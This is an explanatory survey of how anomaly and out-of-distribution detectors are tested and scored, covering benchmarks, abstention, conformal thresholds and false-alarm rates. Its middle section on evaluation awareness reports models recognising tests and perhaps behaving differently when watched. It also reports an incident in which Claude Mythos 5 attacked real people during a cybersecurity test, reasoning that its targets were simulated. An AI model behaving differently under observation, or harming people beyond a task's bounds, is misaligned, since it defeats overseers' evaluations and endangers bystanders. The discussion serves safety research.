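If success is 80% before the change, 50% after it and 70% when the model is told about it, telling the model recovers 20 of the 30 percentage points lost, or about 67%. In the tests, telling the models recovered a substantial part of the loss. Records of their attempts suggest that they often met evidence of the change but failed to work out the cause. Weaker models more often repeated the failed approach and then gave up.

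*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models can identify a change. A model makes a series of decisions, in settings such as finance or healthcare, under a hidden rule that it can investigate by trying out cases. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. One factor stops mattering, another starts to matter, and a third starts to have the opposite effect. Of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash was best at identifying what had changed, scoring 63.7%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 47.6%. The score is a form of F1 and does not measure how quickly a model noticed the change.

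Agents that checked more were not always better at recognising the change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated an average of 16 earlier cases after the change, compared with ten for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but scored only 44.5% on recognition.

When the rule stayed the same, the models' decision scores were 6.2 percentage points higher on average, but GPT-6 Sol's score was almost the same. Wang and colleagues link this to its relatively good recognition of changes. That explanation is doubtful, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised changes almost as well and its score rose by 14.7 points.

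## Testing language and vision-language models

The tests of image classifiers described above require knowing what the model trained on. Developers train large language models on much of the public internet and rarely publish a list of the data, so nobody outside the company can say with confidence that an input is new. Yu and colleagues add that a model may already have trained on the questions that a benchmark's designers meant to hold back.

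Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, raise a second problem. They can name almost anything, so they have no fixed list of known classes. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) concludes that holding back classes no longer works as a way to build anomalies for these models.

### Substitutes for knowing the training data

Test builders can use four substitutes, each of which gives a different kind of assurance.

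| Substitute | What is new | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training cutoff | The facts | The question may look exactly like an old one |
| Newly written or private material | The exact wording | The content may closely resemble public text |
| Invented entities | The name and anything said about it | The rest of the input is familiar |
| Estimates of overlap | Whatever the search fails to find in the training data | Somebody needs access to those data |

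Events after a model's training cutoff are certain to be new to it if the developer states the date correctly and the model can't search the web. But the question "Who won the last World Cup?" has the same wording before and after a final, so a detector that examines the input can't identify anything new. The question tests whether the model allows for the age of its information, and it stops working for newer models that have trained on the result.

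A company's internal memo about parking is unlikely to be in the training data because it is private, but it resembles thousands of public memos. The test's builder also has to send the memo to the model, and if the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer then has a copy.

A test builder who invents entities can control how unfamiliar the input is. In a question about what the fictional Tarvian wren eats, only the name is new, and a model that answers "insects" has probably guessed from real wrens. A made-up notation with its own grammar is much further from anything in the training data. The builder can search the web to check that nobody has used the name or notation before, although a search can't cover private data.

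Researchers can estimate how many test items appear in a model's training data only if that data is open. Exact copies are simple to search for, but paraphrases and translations are harder to find. Even a perfect search shows only that the test items are absent from the training data, not that they are out-of-distribution. For example, a new photograph of a dog is absent from every older training set, but that doesn't make it out-of-distribution.

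### Are the images in OODBench out-of-distribution?

OODBench takes its photographs from four public collections, two of which show streets seen from a car. Each item pairs a photograph with an object listed in its original labels. Lin and colleagues count a pair as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the object has little to do with the main subject of the picture or appears in an unusual form. A bottle at the edge of a wedding photograph would meet the first condition.

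To find such pairs automatically, they used CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a piece of text matches a picture. If S(x, c) is the score for photograph x and object name c, a model flags the pair when

S(x, c) < 0.05, or S(x, c) < S(x, c′) for some other name c′.

A model flags a pair when the name fits the picture badly or another name fits better. Pairs that both models flagged are "hard", and pairs that only one flagged are "simple". The researchers then checked a sample by hand. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. For each pair, one question asks whether the picture contains the object and another asks whether it does not, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

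| Model | Ordinary pairs | Simple OOD pairs | Hard OOD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

These models are several generations old, but the drop in accuracy is large and consistent. Lin and colleagues give three arguments that the drop happens because the pairs are out-of-distribution.

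Their first argument concerns models with open training data. They used the same rules to build a parallel set of pairs from training photographs, then estimated what share of those pairs had a match in each model's training data. A model passed if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share was at most 5%. Because 49 of 50 models passed, they infer that at least 89% of comparable models would pass.

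This shows that the models had seldom trained on those pairs, but ordinary pairs might pass the same test. The calculation would be informative only if ordinary pairs had much more overlap. The 89% figure was also calculated as if the 50 models were independent, although many share training data. Lin and colleagues mention that COCO, one of the four collections, is a common source of training data. Its photographs therefore come from the same source as some of the models' training data, which is the usual definition of in-distribution.

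The second argument extends the first to the benchmark. The researchers measured the statistical distance between sets of data and found that the benchmark pairs were about as close to the parallel set as random parts of that set were to each other. This makes the benchmark a fair stand-in for the parallel set, but adds no evidence that either is out-of-distribution.

For closed models such as GPT-4o, Lin and colleagues have only the drop in accuracy as evidence, and it was similar in size to the drop in open models. But accuracy also falls when a familiar object is tiny, dim or half hidden, and the selection rule tends to select such objects because they match their names poorly. The way they chose the number of scoring models has the same flaw. Accuracy was generally lower on pairs chosen by two scoring models than on pairs chosen by one, three or four. They concluded that two models came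 closest to the true out-of-distribution data, but two models may only have picked harder pictures.

Asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the hard pairs from 63.5% to 73.5%, which suggests that it could already recognise many of the objects. The same request lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, so the effect is not general. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other scoring models changed accuracy by no more than 2.2 percentage points on the four models tested, so the benchmark's difficulty is not specific to those two scoring models.

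OODBench is good evidence that these models overlooked marginal and odd-looking objects, which would matter in a self-driving car, but weak evidence that the objects were out-of-distribution. It also doesn't test whether a model can tell that a picture is unfamiliar, so a perfect score would show only that the model can name difficult objects.

### Tests in which the model must decline to answer

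A language model can say that it is unable to answer, which researchers call abstention. At least three situations can call for it.

| Situation | Example | What the model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| It does not know a fact | Who won yesterday's by-election? | Its information is missing or out of date |
| The question has no definite answer | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kg, if nobody gives its weight? | The question lacks a necessary detail |
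| The input is of an unfamiliar kind | A page of music in a newly invented notation | Its training included nothing similar |

Only the last is OOD detection in the strict sense. The question about the dog resembles many ordinary ones, so a detector of unusual inputs should accept it. Abstaining can also be wrong when an input is unfamiliar, because a capable model might work out the notation and read the page correctly.

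*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of abstention, covers the first two situations. It combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones, and sorts them into six scenarios. Five concern the question itself: nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a detail, or the user's intention is unclear. The sixth, "stale", covers events after the model's training.

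Some of the mathematics and science questions are copies of ordinary problems with everything before the final sentence deleted. A good model should answer the original problem and decline the shortened copy. For stale questions, the correct response depends on the model's cutoff date. A question that one model should decline may be easy for a later one, so the answer key has to be updated.

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that declined every question would have perfect recall, so the researchers also measured the share of abstentions that were appropriate, which was generally high. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between the tested models' scores mean little.

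Recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a dataset of medical questions. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared versions of the Llama model with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and found that size had almost no effect on abstention.

Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the models from which their developers had built them. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail and then solved the problem. When one of them could use up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) to reason instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

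These models, which include GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not describe current systems. But the scores do show that accuracy and abstention can move in opposite directions, because the more accurate models tended to abstain less on stale questions. A newer model's better results in mathematics are therefore no evidence that it has become better at abstaining, which has to be measured separately.

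A model with a low abstention score may still have noticed the problem with a question. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of doubt in the models' reasoning that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't. Abstention tests combine recognising a problem with reporting it, and a developer needs to know which of the two failed in order to fix it.

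### Recognising a test as an environment

A language model may also infer that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a case of recognising an environment, as when an agent detects that the rules of Monopoly have changed. AUROC can likewise measure how well the model distinguishes transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a model and then asked it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could do little better than chance for another.

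Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each company's closed models, newer ones did better. Li and colleagues also summarise an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), which had 1,000 transcripts. The best AUROC on that benchmark was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The two benchmarks use different transcripts, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 does not measure progress.

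Such a test can partly measure how well a model recognises writing style. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations produced by the same six models. Although none of the conversations was a test, the average share of answers pointing to a test was 0.41 for conversations with Claude Opus 4.5, 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. If a benchmark took its real conversations from Claude and its tests from Gemini, a model could score well by distinguishing Claude's writing from Gemini's. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same family of models as the judge.

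Suspicion can also come from the task or from the surroundings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separated these causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with records of AISI staff using the coding assistant Claude Code. They then ran the same kinds of task in a simulated version of the assistant, where another language model played the user and made up the results of commands. Finally, they used the simulator for scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research.

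When the tasks matched, three Claude models could barely tell the simulation from real use. The best picked out the simulated transcript in 62% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. They did much better on the sabotage scenarios, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive. The simulator was therefore fairly convincing, but the models could recognise the test from the task. Souly and colleagues suggest that this may be partly unavoidable, because models probably do not yet do such high-stakes work in real use.

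They also counted how often models suggested, unprompted, that they might be in a test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. Models that raised the possibility did not necessarily believe it, and they often went on to treat the scenario as real.

### Why a rate of 96% does not show recognition

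AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

That is a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. A smoke alarm that sounds in 96% of fires is useless if it also sounds in 96% of kitchens where nothing is burning. Let a be the share of tests in which a model considers that it might be in a test, and b the share of real conversations in which it does so. If this yes-or-no signal is the only evidence, then

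AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b)/2.

With a at 96%, the result depends on b.

| Rate in real use (b) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 96% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.73 |
| 4% | 0.96 |

The first row describes a model that flags both tests and real use as tests and cannot tell them apart. High rates in real use are plausible when somebody asks the model directly, since about half the answers in the EvalDetectBench style experiment labelled real conversations as tests. A model may raise the possibility far less often when nobody asks. The comparison also needs real tasks that resemble the tests. If the tests involve sabotage and the real conversations involve spreadsheets, a difference between a and b may show only that the model recognises unusual tasks.

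A false alarm can do harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident from July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It correctly believed that it was in a test but misjudged how far the test extended.

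The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore did not reliably explain why it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### When the test is blind to developers but not to the model

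A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters most when it changes what the model does. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how strongly the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a choice it made. The connection was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

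Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual internal computation instead of unusual inputs. A developer records a model's internal activity on inputs the model handles acceptably, then flags a later input if the model appears to compute its answer differently. This could catch an ordinary-looking answer that the model gave for an unusual reason. Anthropic's audit was narrower, because its investigators looked for a state they had named in advance.

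A blind test stops developers from tuning a detector to the anomalies, but a language model can still infer from the input that it is being tested. Suppose an organiser hides ten forged invoices among 1,000 genuine ones and doesn't tell the developers what the anomalies are. If a folder name or an oddly worded instruction suggests a test, the model may check every invoice for something wrong. It might not do this for a real accounts department, and the score would then overstate how many forgeries it would catch there.

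In tests of conduct, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it believes its actions have no consequences. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong post, Apollo Research saw so much of this suspicion in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

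An organiser can make a test harder to recognise by planting anomalies in copies of real work and giving the model the same tools and instructions that it has in use. The organiser can then run the same work without the anomalies for comparison. If the model says it suspects a test equally often with and without them, and no more often than in real use, the anomalies probably did not reveal the test. If the model never mentions suspicion, that is weaker evidence, because it can recognise a test without saying so.

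AISI's simulator could also return to an earlier point in a conversation when the model voiced suspicion, and try a different approach. This lowers the recorded rate of suspicion, but it may select conversations in which the suspicion is still present and only harder to see. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be small with current models.

Developers with access to a model's internal activity can test the effect more directly by weakening the signals associated with awareness of being tested and running the same tasks again. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering these signals changed safety-relevant behaviour. In the invoice example, the organiser would compare how many forgeries the model caught before and after the change, and use unrelated tasks to check that the change had not made the model less capable.

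## Scoring a detector and setting its alarm threshold

A detector in use needs one threshold, and its operators usually have to choose it before they have seen any anomalies. They can do this using only normal data, by keeping some normal inputs out of training, deciding what share of those inputs the detector may flag, and setting the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds. A factory willing to flag 5% of its good parts could score 1,000 good parts that the detector has not trained on, and choose the threshold that flags the 50 highest-scoring parts.

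The share of good parts that the detector may flag should depend on how many alarms people can check. If the factory makes 100,000 parts a day and its staff have time to inspect 200, that share can be no more than 0.2%.

### Tuning the threshold on known anomalies

Developers with labelled anomalies often use them to choose the threshold instead. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for finding unfamiliar objects on roads, does this by default, using the threshold that gives the best F1. But a threshold that suits one kind of anomaly may not suit another.

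Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested two thresholds for ODIN, the detector that did best in OD-test, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal data. One threshold flagged 5% of normal photographs. The other made the rates of false alarms and missed anomalies equal, with CIFAR-100 photographs as the sample anomalies.

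| Threshold chosen using | Normal photographs flagged | Tiny ImageNet (objects) missed | LSUN (scenes) missed | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data only | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |

Tuning on CIFAR-100 reduced the misses, but only by flagging almost four times as many normal photographs. That false-alarm rate depended on how hard CIFAR-100 happened to be for this detector rather than on a deliberate choice.

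An easier set of sample anomalies would have caused the opposite problem. If the developers had balanced the two error rates on Tiny ImageNet, both would have been only 4.7%. But a threshold that flags 4.7% of normal photographs raises slightly fewer alarms than one that flags 5%, so the detector would have missed at least 51% of the house numbers.

A second detector in the same paper had different weaknesses. When it flagged 5% of normal photographs, it missed 5% of the house numbers but 14% of Tiny ImageNet. Developers therefore can't assume that a detector will catch a kind of anomaly well just because another detector does.

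Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using the same threshold for every set of anomalies in a test, as an operator would have to. Setting this threshold from normal data controls the number of false alarms but, as the house numbers show, does not limit the number of misses.

### Bounding false alarms with conformal methods

Flagging the top 50 of 1,000 held-out parts doesn't guarantee that the detector will flag exactly 5% of future good parts. Conformal methods give a precise bound. In the version described by Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, a new input with anomaly score s gets the p-value

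p = (1 + number of held-out scores that are at least s) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of held-out normal inputs. The detector flags the input if p is no greater than α, the false-alarm rate that the operators will accept.

Suppose n is 99 and α is 5%. The detector flags an input if at most four held-out scores are at least as high as the input's, because (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. If the input is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. This holds for any detector, however poor, as long as the developers did not train it on the held-out inputs.

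The argument's one assumption is exchangeability, which means that the held-out inputs and the new normal input could swap places without changing the probability of the data. Independent draws from the same source satisfy it, but Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) warn in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that measurements taken over time often don't, because their order carries information.

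The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out inputs, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 of them. Even then, the bound holds only on average over all the held-out sets that the developers might have collected, so the rate with their own set may be higher. Bates and colleagues point out that with 1,600 held-out inputs and a target of 1%, the true rate could still exceed 1.5%. By their formula, the chance of this is about 3%.

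Low targets are harder to meet reliably. With n held-out inputs and a target of α, the true rate typically differs from the target by a fraction of about 1/√(nα). With 999 held-out inputs and a target of 0.1%, the true rate has a 14% chance of being more than double the target. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of this target takes about 100,000 held-out inputs. Bates and colleagues also offer a correction that makes the bound hold for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%, but it raises the p-values, so the detector catches fewer anomalies.

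### When normal data change

Conformal bounds and simpler thresholds both fail if normal data change after the developers set the threshold. Islam and Miranskyy (2026), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, set thresholds using the earlier part of each cloud-computing record and tested them on the later part. On their scale, a perfect detector scores 100, one that never raises an alarm scores 0, and false alarms lower the score. For one application, four neural networks scored between −3,235 and −8,292. Islam and Miranskyy attribute such negative scores to normal readings that had drifted from the training data. A simpler detector, Isolation Forest, scored 47 on the same records.

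The method itself can also make the held-out data differ from the data being tested. In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, Araz and Spannowsky (2026) used data from the LHC Olympics to compare collisions in the range of masses where a new particle might appear with held-out collisions at neighbouring masses. Their classifier's scores were related to mass, so ordinary collisions inside the range scored higher than ordinary collisions outside it. This produced a false excess of about 46 standard deviations, when physicists usually ask for five before claiming a discovery. The excess disappeared when the held-out collisions were reweighted to allow for the difference between the two ranges.

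Operators can check whether the false-alarm bound still holds by calculating p-values for fresh normal inputs. About 5% should be at or below 0.05, about 10% at or below 0.1, and so on. If far more than 5% are at or below 0.05, the bound no longer holds.

Passing this check doesn't show that the detector works. A detector that gave every input a random score would pass, but catch only 5% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the p-values can stay the same after a drastic change in the data, even when the scoring rule is based on complete knowledge of the normal data.

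In *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017) found a similar limit in conformal classifiers. These classifiers return a set of plausible labels, which should be empty for an unfamiliar class. They trained an image network on cats, dogs, string beans and a fictional animal, then showed it mushrooms, and concluded that the standard method does not reliably detect new classes. Conformal methods limit false alarms, but only the underlying score can separate anomalies from familiar inputs.

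### What each measure hides

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Suppose detector A scores half the anomalies above every normal input but can't tell the other half from normal inputs, while detector B scores half the normal inputs below every anomaly but can't tell the other half from anomalies.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
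|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Anomalies missed when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs | 47.5% | 90% |
| Normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies | 90% | 47.5% |

Detector A is better for operators who can check only a few alarms. Detector B is better as a first filter that discards obviously normal inputs and passes everything else to a more careful check. AUROC doesn't show this difference. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends calculating the area under the curve only up to a false-alarm rate people could handle.

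FPR95 describes a single threshold, so it doesn't show how the detector performs at others. A detector can catch nearly all unfamiliar inputs when its threshold lets it flag 5% of normal inputs, but almost none when the limit is 0.1%.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common anomalies are in the test. If a share π of inputs are anomalies, then

precision = π · hit rate / [π · hit rate + (1 − π) · false-alarm rate].

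A detector that catches 95% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal inputs has a precision of 79% in a test with one anomaly for every five normal inputs, the ratio used in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). If one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, its precision is 1.9%. The area under the precision-recall curve can therefore look good only because the test contains too many anomalies. The area also changes if the authors treat normal inputs as the thing to find, so a reader needs to know which group they chose.

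None of these measures shows how far apart the scores of normal inputs and anomalies are. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 1 even if one leaves a wide gap between the two groups and the other leaves almost none. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that gives a better result when the gap is wide, because small errors in the threshold then do less harm. They acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes the result. For example, squaring scores that lie between 0 and 1 keeps the inputs in the same order but changes the gap, so the measure is hard to use for comparing detectors that score on different scales.

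### The two meanings of FPR95

Researchers use the name FPR95 for both of the lower rows in the table of detectors A and B. In the sense defined earlier, normal inputs are the "positive" class, and FPR95 is the share of anomalies accepted. In the other sense, anomalies are the positive class, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies.

The outlier exposure paper treats anomalies as positive, whereas *OpenOOD* (2022), which introduced the shared benchmark, treats normal inputs as positive. A lower figure is better under both conventions, so it is easy to compare figures that use different ones without noticing. Switching conventions can reverse a ranking, because detector A may do better under one and detector B under the other. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*,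 found that papers cite each other's results while switching between the two conventions without saying so.

The sense a paper uses depends on which group the 95% refers to. The word "positive" doesn't reliably identify that group. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls anomalies positive but calculates FPR95 with 95% of the normal data correctly classified. If the text is unclear, the code will show whether the threshold comes from the scores of normal inputs or of anomalies. Published thresholds can also help, because for a given detector and normal dataset, a threshold based on normal inputs stays the same for every set of anomalies, while one based on anomalies usually changes.

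The definition that sets the threshold using normal inputs is closer to real use, because operators can set that threshold in advance. For the other definition, they would need a sample of the anomalies they hope to catch.

### Most alarms are false when anomalies are rare

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are anomalies, and its threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. It then raises false alarms on 5% of the 99,900 normal inputs, or 4,995 in total. The table compares a poor detector and a good one at this threshold with what would be needed for half the alarms to be real.

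| | FPR95 of 60% | FPR95 of 5% | Half the alarms real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies caught | 40 | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,995 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.8% | 1.9% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | about 0.1% |

The improvement in FPR95 more than doubles the number of anomalies caught, but people still have to check about 50 false alarms for each anomaly caught. To catch 95 anomalies with only half of its alarms false, the detector could flag only 95 of the 99,900 normal inputs. That is about one-fiftieth of the false-alarm rate at which FPR95 is measured, so a good FPR95 is little evidence that a detector can meet this target.

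Security researchers have known of the problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson argued that detecting intrusions into computer networks requires a very low false-alarm rate. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in 100, and only rare exceptions reached one in 1,000.

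Even a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 can be too high for a system that takes frequent readings. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) calculates that with a reading every ten seconds, this rate produces a false alarm about every three hours. An engineer responsible for 20 such systems would get around 170 false alarms a day.

### Alarm fatigue and the cost of errors

People tend to ignore constant false alarms, which is called alarm fatigue. Because of it, a lower threshold can reduce the number of anomalies that people act on, even though the detector flags more of them. Measuring the detector alone can't show this effect, so a trial has to include the people who will respond to the alarms.

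Operators can also limit the share of alarms that are false, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on a batch of m inputs.

1. Calculate a conformal p-value for every input and sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Choose q, the largest acceptable share of false alarms.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
4. Flag the k inputs with the lowest p-values.

For 100,000 inputs and a q of 50%, raising 190 alarms requires the 190th-lowest p-value to be at most 190 × 0.5/100,000 = 0.00095, or about 0.1%, as in the example above. Bates and colleagues proved that the average share of false alarms stays at or below q even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out inputs. When Hennhöfer and colleagues set q at 20% in a demonstration on space shuttle data, 18% of alarms were false and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies. The procedure can't improve a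 weak detector. If few anomalies have very low p-values, it flags few inputs or none.

Another approach is to give each kind of error a cost and choose the threshold with the lowest total:

total cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose the good detector in the table could also run at a stricter threshold, where it catches 60 anomalies with 100 false alarms. This avoids 4,895 false alarms but misses 35 more anomalies, so the stricter threshold is better unless a miss is more than 4,895/35, or about 140, times as bad as a false alarm. That seems unlikely for a scratched mug but is easy to believe for a crack in an aircraft part.

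When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, developers can cap the miss rate instead of assigning a weight to each miss. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, did this for a system that looks for drug damage in images of mouse liver, making the false-alarm rate as low as possible within the cap. The system missed 0.16% of the diseased tissue and flagged 0.35% of the healthy tissue. Both methods require an estimate of the miss rate, which developers can measure only on anomalies they have examples of. For unknown unknowns, they can't measure the miss rate or how much harm a miss would do.

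### How uncertain is the score?

A test uses a limited number of inputs, so its score would change if someone repeated it with different ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) recalculated AUROC on OpenOOD so that, with 99% confidence, it did not understate the false-alarm rates. This lowered most scores by one to two percentage points. Nearest-neighbour distance, for example, fell from 0.907 to 0.897 on the near anomalies for CIFAR-10. New detectors often outscore existing ones by less than that. A small lead can still be real, because the choice of inputs affects the scores of all detectors tested on them in similar ways, but researchers need to compare the detectors input by input to show it.

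This correction covers only the normal inputs. The choice of anomalies can matter far more, because examples of the same type are not independent tests. If a detector misses one photograph of a house number, it will probably miss similar ones for the same reason.

ODIN's results show how large the difference can be. At the threshold that flagged 5% of normal photographs, it missed 4.3%, 11.4% and 50.9% of the three sets of anomalies, an average of 22.2%. Suppose each set had 10,000 images. Treating all 30,000 as independent tests gives a 95% interval of

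22.2% ± 1.96 × √(0.222 × 0.778 / 30,000) = 22.2% ± 0.5 percentage points.

This interval describes how precisely the test measured the average for these three sets. Somebody who wants to know about other types of anomaly has only three results to go on. Their standard deviation is 25.1 percentage points, and the multiplier for a 95% interval based on three values is 4.30, so the interval is

22.2% ± 4.30 × 25.1 / √3 = 22.2% ± 62 percentage points.

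A miss rate can't be negative, so the interval runs from 0% to about 85%. This is only a rough guide, because three values are too few to check the bell-curve assumption behind it. Adding a million more images of each type would hardly change the interval. With 30 types and the same spread, the margin would shrink to about nine percentage points, but the interval would still apply only to types like those in the test.

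Reporting each type separately shows this uncertainty. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) calculates FPR95 for each class of anomaly in NINCO and averages the results, so that classes with more photographs don't count for more. Graf and colleagues average their miss rates over types for the same reason.

### What a report should state

- how many normal inputs, anomalies and types of anomaly the test contained
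- which data the developers used to set the threshold
- the false-alarm rate on fresh normal inputs at that threshold
- the share of each type of anomaly that the detector caught at the same threshold
- which group the 95% in FPR95 refers to
- how many alarms to expect per day, and what share would be real if anomalies are as rare as they are in use
- an interval for the score that reflects the number of types as well as the number of inputs

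## How far a result carries over to untested anomalies

A detector that catches every type of anomaly in a test may still miss one it wasn't tested on. A short proof shows that further testing can't rule this out.

1. With a fixed threshold, a detector accepts some inputs and flags the rest.
2. It has to accept some inputs, because a detector that flags everything is useless.
3. Suppose a new kind of anomaly produces only inputs that the detector accepts.
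4. The detector then misses all of them, however well it did on other anomalies.

The proof doesn't show that such anomalies are worth worrying about. Suppose an ideal detector accepts every photograph of a cat and nothing else. It could miss only an odd selection of cat photographs, such as the same one repeated a thousand times, and most operators wouldn't mind missing that. The important question is whether training on normal data alone can bring a detector close to this ideal, and the answer depends on what the anomalies are like.

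### Anomalies that leave the score unchanged

In the proof above, a stricter threshold might have caught the anomalies. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that sometimes no threshold would help. For almost any score that a detector computes from one input at a time, there are anomalies on which the score's AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. This holds even if the score uses complete knowledge of the normal data.

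A detector gives many different inputs the same score. A source of anomalies can produce some of these inputs more often than the normal source does and still produce each score exactly as often. At any threshold, the detector then flags the same share of anomalies as of normal inputs.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, each normal input is a pair of independent numbers, both from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of a pair depends only on its distance from (0, 0). To make anomalies, they move each normal point onto the diagonal line where both numbers are equal, without changing its distance from (0, 0). For instance, (1.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 1), because 1.4² + 0.2² = 1² + 1². The line is obvious on a plot, but a detector that scores points by density does no better than chance, and a typicality test based on the density also fails.

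Any score that is better at detecting some anomalies is worse at detecting others. For example, a score based on the difference between a point's two numbers would easily detect anomalies where that difference is always zero. But it would do no better than chance on points whose two numbers are both 100 too high, which would be easy to detect using the density.

The proof covers only detectors that evaluate inputs one at a time. A detector that examines a whole batch could find the line, much as the LHC Olympics teams looked for a cluster of masses, but it would miss some other changes.

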